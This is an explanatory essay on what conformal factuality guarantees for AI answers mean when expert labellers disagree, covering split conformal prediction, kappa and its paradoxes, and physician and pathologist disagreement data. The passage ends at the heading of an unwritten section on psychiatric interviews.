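# What a factuality guarantee means when experts disagree on the truth

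## Coverage guarantees and measures of expert agreement

A factuality guarantee is a statement that an AI system's answer is correct, by some stated standard, with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. Researchers developed these guarantees because AI systems sometimes give fluent but false answers to questions in medicine, law and science, and users often can't quickly tell which answers are false. The guarantee comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction, which needs example answers that people have already marked right or wrong. In many professional fields, the people marking the answers disagree with one another.

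Suppose a company sells a hospital an AI system whose answers are "90% guaranteed correct". A doctor asks whether an elderly patient should start a blood thinner after one short episode of irregular heartbeat, and the system answers yes. Five heart specialists review the answer; three accept it and two reject it. We can't tell from the 90% figure whether this is one of the 10% of errors the company allowed for or a correct answer that two specialists misjudged, because the figure is based on earlier examples that similar specialists had to mark. Understanding what the figure does mean requires some mathematics of coverage and some statistics of agreement between people.

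### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out the mathematical framework of conformal prediction in a 2005 book. Most users today choose the split version, which works with any model that has already been trained. For example, a model might assign a probability to each possible diagnosis from a photograph of a rash. Although those probabilities may be badly off, split conformal prediction turns them into a prediction set, a list of diagnoses that contains the right one with at least the probability the user asks for. That probability is the target level, 1 − α, where α is the permitted error rate.

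*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure. It starts with a calibration set of perhaps 500 labelled cases that played no part in training the model. Each case gets a score, which is high when the model's output fits the label badly. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true label, so if the model gave the right diagnosis a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.1. When the n scores are sorted from smallest to largest, the threshold is the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up if that isn't a whole number. For a new patient, the prediction set contains every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

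With 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, which is 0.80 in this example. For a new patient, the model gives 0.55 to eczema, 0.25 to psoriasis, 0.15 to a fungal infection and 0.05 to a drug reaction. The four scores are 0.45, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. Only the first two are under the threshold, so the prediction set is eczema and psoriasis.

To see why such a list should contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time, imagine adding the score of the new patient's true diagnosis, still unknown, to the 19 old scores. If nothing sets the new patient apart from the calibration patients, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It is at or below the threshold when it takes one of the first 18 places, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. The same reasoning explains the n + 1. The 17th smallest score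 covers 17 of the 19 old scores, or 89.5%, but using it as the threshold would give the new patient coverage of only 17/20, or 85%.

In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove the coverage guarantee for any model, any distribution of the data and any size of calibration set. A bad model still meets the guarantee, but its prediction sets are larger. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores are random noise, the prediction set is a random selection of labels just large enough to reach the target coverage. Too small a calibration set also makes prediction sets larger. With eight cases and α = 0.1, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist, so the method lists every possible label. The list is certain to include the right label but does not help anyone identify it.

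The calibration cases must be ones the model was not trained on. A model usually fits its training cases better than new ones, so scores from the training cases would be too low and would make the threshold too low.

The coverage guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the joint probability of the data stays the same when their order changes. Independent draws from a single source satisfy it. So do files drawn at random without replacement from a hospital archive, even though those draws aren't independent. Calibrating on one hospital's patients and then using the threshold on another's generally violates it. The data are pairs of a case and its label, so if junior doctors label the calibration cases and professors judge the new answer, the pairs may not be exchangeable even when the patients are.

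Coverage needs a slightly different definition for free text, because an answer written in sentences is not a label from a list. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, count an answer as correct when a reference supports it, so coverage is the probability that a reference supports the answer.

### An average over cases and over calibration sets

The 90% is marginal coverage, an average over both possible new cases and possible calibration sets. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026), a study of radiotherapy planning, likewise takes the probability over the joint draw of the calibration examples and the future patient. The hospital, though, has one calibration set and one patient with an irregular heartbeat, and the 90% is not guaranteed for that patient.

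The calibration set determines the threshold, so a system's long-run coverage depends on which cases happen to be in that set and may be above or below 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of this long-run coverage, a result of Vovk's. For 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, it is a beta distribution with parameters 18 and 2. Its mean is 0.90, but about 42% of calibration sets lead to coverage under 90%, and roughly one in twelve leads to coverage under 80%. With 1,000 calibration cases, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates suggest a set of about that size. A buyer who hears "90% guaranteed" could therefore reasonably ask how many calibration cases were used.

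The guarantee is an average over cases, and a bigger calibration set doesn't change that. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. The prediction sets always contain the right label for people in A and never for people in B, so marginal coverage is exactly 90% and the guarantee holds. Similarly, if group A were clear medical questions and group B were questions on which specialists disagree, a system could miss the reference label on every question in B and still achieve 90% coverage, provided those questions make up no more than a tenth of the total.

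The stronger property, conditional coverage, would require 90% coverage for every particular kind of input. No method can achieve this in general without further assumptions about the data. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) is about measuring how far a given system falls short. Another option is to require 90% coverage within each of a few groups chosen beforehand. To do this for contested questions, one must know in advance which questions are contested.

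### Voted labels and label distributions

So far, each case has come with a "true label", but in medicine this is rare. Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023) observe in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* that establishing a patient's actual condition would usually take invasive and expensive tests, so the labels in medical datasets come from doctors' ratings.

The panel is the group of annotators whose ratings supply the labels. Most datasets keep only the voted label, which is the label that the largest number of panel members chose. For the blood-thinner answer, the voted label is "correct", by three to two, and the dataset doesn't record the two objections. A dataset can instead keep the label distribution, which is the share of expert judgement behind each possible label. Here it is 0.6 for "correct" and 0.4 for "incorrect". Voted coverage is coverage measured against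 the voted label, and aggregated coverage is coverage measured against a label drawn at random from the label distribution. The two are equal when the panel is unanimous, so how much the choice between them matters depends on how often, and how widely, the experts split.

### Kappa and its relatives

The simplest measure of agreement is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two annotators give the same label. It has an obvious weakness. Two doctors who both say "yes" to nearly everything will match most of the time even if neither of them reads the case. In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, kappa, which subtracts the agreement that one would expect by chance:

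κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two doctors agree on 80 of 100 cases, and each says yes in 70. If their verdicts were independent, both would say yes in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and both would say no in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would agree 58% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means their agreement is roughly halfway between chance and perfect.

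Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels and assumes that every case receives the same number of ratings, as *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines Krippendorff's alpha as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Alpha works with any number of annotators, allows for missing ratings, and can count a small difference on a graded scale as less disagreement than a large one.

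Researchers often describe these coefficients with words such as "fair", "moderate" or "substantial". James notes that the cut-offs are not universally accepted, so the number is a safer guide than the word. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, distinguish reliability, the agreement of one rater with another, from validity, the agreement of a rater with a gold standard. The coefficients measure reliability, so two doctors who learned the same mistake can score highly even though both are wrong.

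### When one label is rare

Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. Keep the two doctors agreeing on exactly 80 of 100 cases, and change only how often each of them says yes:

| Yes verdicts per doctor | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 70 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 85 | 0.745 | 0.22 |
| 90 | 0.82 | −0.11 |

As "no" labels become rarer, the agreement expected by chance rises towards the observed agreement, and kappa falls. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this as a paradox in 1990. Shankar and Bangdiwala reproduce it with constructed tables in which 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 or 0.32, depending on the balance of labels, and 90% agreement gives −0.05. Feinstein and Cicchetti also noticed that annotators who use the labels at different rates can get a higher kappa than annotators who use them at similar rates. In two of Shankar and Bangdiwala's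 tables with 60% raw agreement, kappa is 0.13 when both annotators lean towards "yes" and 0.26 when they lean in opposite directions.

Real experts produce the same pattern. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) uses data from two veterinary eye specialists who examined 60 dogs for a hereditary abnormality and decided whether each was fit for breeding. On the left eyes, they agreed in 53 of 60 cases (88%), but kappa was 0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.38). When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that the two verdicts were about equally common, but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

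Critics of kappa would call the 0.18 misleading. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* sets out their complaint that two raters may call most cases positive because they correctly recognise that most are, and kappa cannot credit that expertise. Its correction for chance assumes a rater who always guesses, which is a poor description of a specialist. Several alternatives deduct less for chance agreement when labels are lopsided. One of them, Gwet's AC1, is 0.86 for the same left eyes. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another, the B-statistic, while Kowalska and colleagues would keep kappa and report supplementary figures next to it.

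The specialists agreed much less, however, on which eyes to fail. One failed two eyes and the other failed seven, with only one eye in common. Kowalska and colleagues compute agreement separately for each verdict and get 94% for "fit to breed" and 22% for "unfit". Anyone who relies on the examination to keep affected dogs from breeding should worry about the 22%, and a kappa of 0.18 reflects this low agreement far better than a raw agreement of 88% or an AC1 of 0.86.

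A low kappa sometimes tells us nothing about how often annotators agreed. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media commentary about harms from AI, kappa dropped to 0.000 on some subsets where one of two annotators had chosen the dominant label every time. If one annotator always says yes, observed agreement and chance agreement both equal the other annotator's share of yes verdicts. Kappa's numerator is the difference between the two, so it is zero whether the annotators matched on 60% of the cases or on 99%.

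Calibration data for a factuality guarantee will often be lopsided, because a strong model gets most questions right. "Incorrect" is then the rare label, and it is also the one the threshold is meant to catch. On such data, a panel can reach 90% raw agreement even if its members rarely identify the same errors. The useful figures are the agreement on "incorrect" alone and the number of cases behind it, which raw agreement and kappa don't show.

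## Where human judgement enters a factuality guarantee

A paragraph-long answer is hard to label "correct" or "incorrect" because it can contain nine true statements and one false one. In 2024 Mohri and Hashimoto addressed this with conformal factuality, a method in which the system deletes the doubtful parts of an answer before the user sees it. Later guarantees for text build on this method.

Ordinary split conformal prediction produces a list of possible labels, but nobody can list all possible paragraphs. Mohri and Hashimoto instead make the answer less specific until it is likely enough to be correct. If the reference gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace as Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, it implies "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" and the vaguer "Lincoln was born in the United States", but not "Lincoln was born in Idaho". When y* is the reference and y is the answer, y* ⇒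 y means that the reference implies the answer, and E(y) is the set of all statements that imply y. Mohri and Hashimoto count the answer as correct exactly when y* belongs to E(y), so E(y) takes the place of the prediction set. A vaguer answer has a larger E(y), and an empty answer has the largest because every statement implies it.

### From a paragraph to a threshold

The procedure starts with a set of calibration questions and the system's answers to them. A language model (Mohri and Hashimoto used OpenAI's GPT-4) splits each answer into claims, or separately checkable statements. Each claim then gets a score, which should be high when the claim is probably true. In Mohri and Hashimoto's main experiments, GPT-4 wrote five more answers to the same question, and a claim's score was the number of those answers that contained it.

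People come in at the next step. For every claim in the calibration answers, somebody decides whether the reference supports it. Suppose that one calibration question is about the elderly patient with the irregular heartbeat, and that the system's answer contains seven claims. The scores and labels here are invented, with the scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
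| This kind of irregular heartbeat raises the risk of stroke | 0.95 | factual |
| Blood thinners lower that risk | 0.90 | factual |
| Blood thinners make bleeding more likely | 0.85 | factual |
| For this patient, the benefit outweighs the danger of bleeding | 0.70 | subjective |
| Kidney function affects the dose | 0.60 | factual |
| Aspirin protects against stroke equally well | 0.40 | false |
| A wearable monitor can detect further episodes | 0.30 | factual |

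The threshold for a single answer is the lowest cut-off above which every claim has support, which is the score of the highest-scoring unsupported claim. If the fourth claim counts as supported, the only unsupported claim is the one about aspirin, so the threshold for this answer is 0.40. A filter set there keeps the first five claims. It removes the false claim about aspirin, but also the true claim about wearable monitors, which scored lower.

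Doing this for all n calibration answers gives n thresholds, and the usual split conformal rule picks the final threshold from them. With 19 calibration answers and α = 0.1, it picks the 18th smallest, say 0.62. No person checks anything after that. When a new question arrives, the system writes an answer, splits it into claims, scores them and deletes those that score 0.62 or less. GPT-4 then merges the remaining claims into readable prose.

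### The theorem

Mohri and Hashimoto prove that this works if the calibration pairs of question and reference are exchangeable with the new pair, and if a high enough threshold deletes the whole answer. For any α of at least 1/(n + 1),

P(the reference supports the filtered answer) ≥ 1 − α

If no two thresholds are equal and deleting a claim can never turn a supported answer into an unsupported one, the probability that a filtered answer is supported is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration answers. With 19 calibration answers and α = 0.1, this upper bound is 95%. The probability applies to the whole answer, so a filtered answer with ten supported claims and one unsupported claim counts as an error.

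The proof uses the ranking argument from ordinary split conformal prediction, with thresholds in place of scores. The new answer has its own threshold, which is unknown because nobody has labelled the answer's claims. By the ranking argument, this threshold is at or below the final threshold with probability at least 1 − α. When it is, the filter is strict enough to remove every unsupported claim from the new answer.

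This argument assumes only that whoever judges support answers yes or no and accepts an empty answer. It does not depend on what is true. Because the judge accepts an empty answer, every answer has some safe threshold, but the theorem also counts an empty answer as correct. That includes the case where the filter removed everything from GPT-4's biography of the Colombian high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera, and the system told the user that it was uncertain and recommended a search engine.

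"Correct" here means "supported by this reference, according to this judge", and the person who sets up the system chooses both. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest that the reference can be as broad as the relevant Wikipedia pages, or all the facts a Google search can reach. They concede in a footnote that implication "can be ambiguous" and say that the guarantee holds for any definition of it. They name domain experts, crowd workers and automated fact-checkers as possible judges.

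This generality is convenient for the mathematics, but it leaves the hard decision to the user. Suppose a company hires five heart specialists to judge support, and they accept the claim about benefit and bleeding by three to two. The theorem requires a single verdict, so the company needs a rule for combining the five. It could go by the majority, require all five to agree, or follow the most senior specialist. Each rule returns a yes or a no, so each gives a valid 90% guarantee, even though the claim has support under the majority rule but not under the unanimity rule. A doctor reading "90%" couldn't tell which rule the company had used.

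### Four labels made into two

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on the first 50 inputs from each of three datasets: FActScore (requests for short biographies), Natural Questions (real Google search queries) and MATH (competition mathematics problems). They had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier factuality studies, so they labelled GPT-4's claims themselves, checking them with Google. They finished labelling before running any experiments, so the results could not influence the labels.

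Each claim received one of four labels: factual, subjective, unverifiable or false. The theorem allows only two labels, so Mohri and Hashimoto counted "factual" and "subjective" claims as supported, and "unverifiable" and "false" claims as unsupported.

For biographies this seems reasonable. GPT-4 described the Venezuelan athlete Roxana Diaz as "known for her speed, agility, and determination on the track", and a reader who disagrees is not harmed. In medicine the same convention has larger consequences. A specialist who accepts the earlier claim that the benefit outweighs the danger of bleeding might mark it "factual". Another might consider it a matter of judgement and mark it "subjective", a third might find no trial in patients like this one and mark it "unverifiable", and a fourth who would withhold the drug might mark it "false". The claim passes under the first two labels and fails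 under the last two. Yet the second and third specialists may hold nearly the same view of the evidence and differ only in how they label a claim that the evidence does not settle.

In the table above, the highest-scoring unsupported claim is the one about aspirin, at 0.40. If "subjective" counts as unsupported, the highest is the claim about benefit and bleeding, at 0.70. The threshold for this answer then rises from 0.40 to 0.70, and a filter set there keeps three claims instead of five. It also removes the claim about kidney function, which nobody disputes, because that claim scored 0.60. In general, an answer's new threshold is the larger of its old threshold and the score of its highest-scoring subjective claim. The change therefore never lowers a threshold, and it would have left this one at 0.40 if the subjective claim had scored 0.35.

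One label can also affect every future user. Suppose the two largest of the 19 calibration thresholds are 0.62 and 0.66. The final threshold is the 18th smallest, so it is 0.62. If this answer's threshold moves from 0.40 to 0.70, it becomes the largest, 0.66 becomes the 18th smallest, and the system deletes every claim that scores 0.66 or less. If two of the 19 answers each contained a subjective claim with a score of 0.90, the final threshold would rise to 0.90, and only the first of the seven claims in the table would be kept.

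The 90% guarantee holds in each of these cases by the standard used to calibrate it. The guarantee can mislead users when a company calibrates by one standard and they assume the other. Suppose a system achieves exactly 90% coverage with subjective claims counted as supported, and 15% of its filtered answers contain at least one subjective claim. The stricter standard counts all of that 15% as errors. The total error rate is then 15% if every answer in the original 10% with errors also contains a subjective claim, and 25% if none does, so coverage by the stricter standard is between 75% and 85%.

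Neither convention suits a medical product well. If subjective claims count as supported, the recommendation, which the doctor will act on, passes automatically, even if other specialists would reject it. If they count as unsupported, the filter tends to delete recommendations and keep textbook facts. A buyer should at least find out which convention the seller used.

Mohri and Hashimoto's 2024 results are now mostly of historical interest because they come from GPT-4, which is several generations old. Fewer than a third of GPT-4's biographies were free of unsupported claims. Filtering raised that share to about 80% and kept roughly half of the claims. On the search queries, filtering raised the share of fully supported answers from 78% to 93% and removed about a quarter of the claims. On the mathematics problems, the share could rise from 75% to 95%. To check the theorem, Mohri and Hashimoto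 split each dataset in half at random 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. Average coverage was close to the target, but with only 25 calibration inputs, its standard deviation across splits was about 9 percentage points. The same people had labelled both halves, so the test confirms that the method reproduces the labellers' standard on new answers, but not that anyone else would have accepted their labels.

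### What the later methods improve

Most work since 2024 has tried to fix two weaknesses: the guarantee is only an average over all questions, and the filter deletes too much. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) addressed both in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*. They let the threshold vary with features of the question and the answer, so coverage holds within each of several groups chosen beforehand, such as medical topics. In their experiment with Wikipedia biographies, the original method was less reliable for obscure people than for famous ones, and their method removed the difference.

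They also let the promised probability vary. In one example, they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, how often people need a shingles vaccine. A 90% guarantee required removing almost all of the answer, so their method kept nearly all of it with a 63% guarantee instead. Across the medical questions, the method set probabilities between 50% and 85%, with the aim of keeping at least 70% of the claims.

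Even if a company could identify the contested questions beforehand and make them one of the groups, the 90% guarantee for that group would still be based on one label per claim, which leaves out the minority's views.

Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, objected that a variable probability is unsuitable for high-stakes uses, where the user needs a fixed one. Their method, MACI, keeps the target fixed, calibrates each group separately and combines scores from three language models. On medical questions with a 90% target, it kept 50% of the claims, compared with 31% for Cherian and colleagues' method held to the same fixed target and 2% for the original method.

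Noh and colleagues also criticised the earlier methods for letting a single claim, the highest-scoring false one, determine the threshold for an answer. MACI ranks the claims by score and multiplies the scores from the top down, so the threshold reflects all the claims down to the first false one. The threshold is therefore less sensitive to a poor score, but it is still sensitive to a disputed label, because the label decides where the multiplication stops. In the blood-thinner example, the product down to the aspirin claim is about 0.12, but if the claim about benefit and bleeding counts as unsupported, the multiplication stops there, at about 0.51. These figures leave out a random adjustment that MACI makes at the boundary.

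Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues changed the definition of a correct answer in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025). In mathematics, a true step can be useless if the filter has deleted the step before it. In their example, a problem about points on a straight line, the original method deleted an expression for the slope but kept the next step, which sets that expression equal to another. They therefore require every step to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the steps before it. A language model draws a graph of which steps depend on which, and when the filter removes a step, it also removes every step that relies on it. On the MATH problems, this version reached 90% coverage and kept about 80% of the claims.

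*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about how far an AI agent can safely depart from tested behaviour, but one of its experiments filters medical answers. The experiment limits the expected share of false claims among those that remain, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto allow no false claims. The share is harder to control because deleting a true claim can raise it, for example from one false claim in four to one in three. Prinster and colleagues extended the theory to losses that can rise as well as fall, and in the experiment the share stayed at or below its target.

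A limit on the share of false claims softens the effect of a disputed label. If a filtered answer has four true claims and one that specialists dispute, the dispute decides whether 0% or 20% of the answer is false, whereas under the all-or-nothing rule it decides whether the whole answer passes. Cherian and colleagues' biography experiment softens the effect similarly by tolerating up to three false claims per answer. Researchers introduced both tolerances for reasons other than disagreement between annotators, and neither method can distinguish a disputed claim from one that everybody rejects.

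Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the approach on systems that receive relevant documents along with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. At high targets, the filter often left answers empty or uninformative, but this didn't show up in the usual measure of factuality, which counts an empty answer as correct. Coverage also failed to hold when the new questions differed from the calibration questions, or when Chen and colleagues planted misleading claims. They assumed that the system always has a reference from which the true answer follows. This excludes questions that divide a profession, where one document may support an answer that another contradicts.

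### Who judged the claims

The labels behind these guarantees come from a small number of sources:

| Work | Calibration answers | Judge of each claim |
|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | Biographies, search queries, mathematics | The researchers |
| Cherian and colleagues | Medical questions, biographies | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| Rubin-Toles and colleagues | Mathematics, verbal reasoning | Human annotators |
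| Noh and colleagues | Medical questions, biographies | GPT-3.5-Turbo (labels from Cherian and colleagues) |
| | Questions from 32 professional fields | The experts who wrote the questions |
| Chen and colleagues | Biographies, search queries, mathematics | GPT-5-nano |
| Prinster and colleagues | Medical questions | GPT-3.5-Turbo (labels from Cherian and colleagues) |

After 2024, language models did most of the judging because human annotation was expensive. Cherian and colleagues wanted thousands of calibration answers and say they were avoiding that expense. Three of the methods in the table now use their medical labels. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, GPT-4o split them into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo classified each claim by whether a reference answer supported it. Doctors' judgement enters only through some of the reference answers. In K-QA, one of the four collections of questions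 in the dataset, physicians wrote the references for 201 of 1,077 questions and a language model wrote the rest. For the questions with model-written references, "90% factual" means that one language model will usually rate the answer as consistent with what another wrote.

Chen and colleagues used a single small model, GPT-5-nano, for even more of the work. It split the answers, labelled the claims and, for the mathematics problems, also wrote the reference material. They compared its labels with human ones, though how well model judges match experts is a separate question. Even a judge that matched one specialist perfectly would return only that specialist's yes or no and leave out the views of colleagues who disagree.

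The best expert labels in the table come from ExpertQA, a dataset for which 484 specialists wrote questions based on their own work and then checked the claims in language models' answers. Noh and colleagues call it the most rigorously labelled of their three datasets. Their method, MACI, had its smallest advantage on this dataset at a 90% target. It kept roughly 15% to 22% of the claims, while the two older methods kept 13% and 17%. ExpertQA's questions are also harder, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the smaller advantage is due to the labels. To use the dataset, Noh and colleagues had to reduce the experts' detailed annotations to a single true-or-false label for each claim.

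None of the six methods accounts for disagreement between annotators. Each calibrates on a single yes-or-no verdict for each claim or set of claims. Noh and colleagues measure disagreement between language models instead. They found that different models catch different false claims, and argued for combining the models' scores for this reason. They also instructed the models to score a claim between 0.4 and 0.6 if it is "debated" or only partly supported. One of the scoring rules that Chen and colleagues tried is stricter, and treats a claim as contradicted if any sentence in the reference contradicts it.

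With either rule, a disputed claim tends to get a low score, so the filter deletes it sooner. That is sensible, but it doesn't remove the problem, because the scores only rank the claims. The labels determine the cutoff for deletion, and they still record a disputed claim as simply true or false.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues are the most candid about their reliance on human judgement. They decline to define when one step is "deducible" from another, because a step that is immediate to a professional mathematician may not be to a schoolchild. Their annotators judged each step on the assumption that the steps it relies on were true, and separately judged whole sets of steps. Calibrating on the first kind of label gave the promised coverage on the second, which suggests that the result doesn't depend much on the labelling procedure. But this doesn't show whether a different group of annotators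 would have made the same judgements. Rubin-Toles and colleagues acknowledge that their outputs are correct only by "the annotator's subjective notion of truth", even in mathematics, where experts disagree less than in most fields.

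## Measuring how far doctors disagree

HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 to test AI models, provides the closest evidence on how often doctors would disagree when labelling AI answers. For part of it, doctors judged whether a model's answer met a written criterion, such as telling the user to seek emergency care. This is nearly the same task as judging, for a factuality guarantee, whether a claim is supported.

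*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. A case is one answer paired with one of 34 criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance. They agreed about 78% of the time, which gives a kappa a little below 0.4.

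### Strict doctors, hard criteria and everything else

Borgohain and Mariathas coded each mark as 1 (met) or 0 (not met) and split the variance in the marks by source. Differences in how strict the physicians are account for 2.4% of it, and differences in how hard the criteria are to meet account for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% comes from neither.

The 2.4% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in the physicians' pass rates, so most physicians are about equally strict. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven physicians who marked most unusually, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so a company can't fix its labels by dropping a few outlying doctors.

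The 81.8% is the share of variance that neither the physician nor the criterion explains, and disagreement may not be the cause of all of it. Borgohain and Mariathas describe it as noise in judgement, meaning a doctor's particular reaction to a particular case plus the same doctor's inconsistency from one day to the next. But their model has no term for the case itself, so differences between cases can also count toward the 81.8%. If two physicians agreed on every case, and half the answers were good and half bad, nearly all the variance could still be left unexplained.

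Their other figures allow a rough correction. Two marks on the same case differ about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no marks, the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. So about 60% of the variance comes from physicians marking the same case differently. Of the 81.8 percentage points, a little under 60 are disagreement and a little over 20 are differences between answers that the physicians agree about.

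Borgohain and Mariathas also analysed the splits directly, which avoids the problem. The criterion explains between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree, depending on the statistical model. Medical specialty explains almost none of it. None of 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Physicians also split no less often within their own specialty, but this test is weak because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases the physician had marked.

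### Missing context and middling answers

An obvious explanation for the splits is that the medicine itself is uncertain. HealthBench has tags that make it possible to test this, because physicians had separately agreed, for some of the questions, on what kind of uncertainty each one involved. Borgohain and Mariathas matched the tags to 8,526 cases:

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Cases with a split |
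|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Real medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Doctors split on 13.2% of questions with no uncertainty (odds of 0.152) and on 28.0% of questions with missing context or unclear wording (odds of 0.389), so the odds of a split are 2.55 times as high in the second group. Real medical ambiguity multiplies the odds by 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25), so any effect it has is probably modest.

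Disagreement among the HealthBench physicians was lowest (19.2%) on the group of criteria about hedging, which concern how an answer handles uncertainty, and highest (30.0%) on the group about asking the user for more context. The low figure for hedging is surprising, but it doesn't show that doctors agree about uncertain medicine. The physicians were judging whether an answer met a criterion, and they can agree on that without agreeing on the treatment. Two heart specialists who would make opposite decisions about a blood thinner can both see that an answer mentions the risk of bleeding. A company can therefore expect something like HealthBench's level of disagreement if it asks its labellers "does the reference support this claim?", but the result offers little reassurance if it asks them "is this the right treatment?"

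Filling in missing context is the most practical remedy the analysis suggests, but most of the disagreement would remain. The tags explain only about 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians split, and physicians split in about one in eight cases even when the question had no tagged uncertainty.

Disagreement also depends on the answer's quality. Physicians mostly agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on middling ones. Physicians split on only 1.9% of cases where more than 94% of the answer's marks were passes, compared with 38.5% where fewer than half were. This is partly arithmetic, because an answer that physicians often split on can't have a pass rate near 100%. When Borgohain and Mariathas excluded each case's own marks from the quality calculation, the share of variation that quality explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%, but the relationship remained.

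The main limit of the data is that 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders. Nearly every split is therefore one against one, which could mean that the profession is evenly divided or that one grader holds a view few colleagues share. Physicians also had to mark yes or no even when they thought an answer half met a criterion. No physician marked the same case twice, so lasting differences of opinion can't be distinguished from carelessness or a change of mind.

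### Breast biopsies

In the Breast Pathology Study (B-Path), 115 pathologists from eight US states each diagnosed 60 breast biopsies from a set of 240, using one slide per biopsy. *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) compared the resulting 6,900 readings with a reference diagnosis from three experts. The experts had read every slide independently and then discussed those they disagreed on. The pathologists matched the reference diagnosis in 75.3% of readings.

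Agreement varied greatly with the diagnosis. It was lowest for atypia, which means abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of cancer later. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) is a growth of cancerous cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. In a follow-up, 49 of the pathologists read their slides again at least nine months later, which gives a measure of how far a pathologist agrees with himself or herself:

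| Diagnosis | Pathologist matches the experts | Two pathologists match each other | Same pathologist gives the same diagnosis twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 89% | 92% |
| DCIS | 84% | 79% | 84% |
| Atypia | 48% | 43% | 53% |
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 77% | 84% |

For atypia, a pathologist agrees with his or her own earlier reading only slightly more often than with a colleague's. Much of the disagreement about atypia therefore can't come from rival schools of pathology, because members of a school would give the same reading each time. Borgohain and Mariathas use the 53% figure for atypia to suggest that inconsistency within each physician could make up 20% to 40% of their unexplained remainder. This estimate is speculative, since atypia is the hardest of the four diagnoses and grading an AI answer is a different task.

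The three experts also disagreed with one another. Before their discussions, they were unanimous on 180 of the 240 biopsies, and for atypia their individual diagnoses matched the eventual reference 80% of the time. "Misclassified" in this study means "different from what the three experts settled on". There is no evidence that the experts' diagnoses predict what happens to patients better than the other pathologists' diagnoses do.

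A later test would rarely resolve these disagreements, because the biopsy is usually the test used to settle other disputes. In practice a pathologist can ask for more slides or special stains, but the study did not allow this. Following the patient for years would not settle an individual case of atypia either, because the diagnosis describes a risk, and a woman who never develops cancer may still have had atypia.

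The 75.3% also depends on the mix of cases. Researchers deliberately made atypia 30% of the test set, although it appears in only 4% to 10% of breast biopsies. Reweighting the same readings to match American women in their fifties gives 92.3% agreement with the experts. Yet if one of those women received a diagnosis of atypia, the experts would confirm it only about 38% of the time. A calibration set that copies ordinary practice would therefore show high agreement on average, but its labels would be very unreliable for patients diagnosed with atypia.

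### Psychiatric interviews

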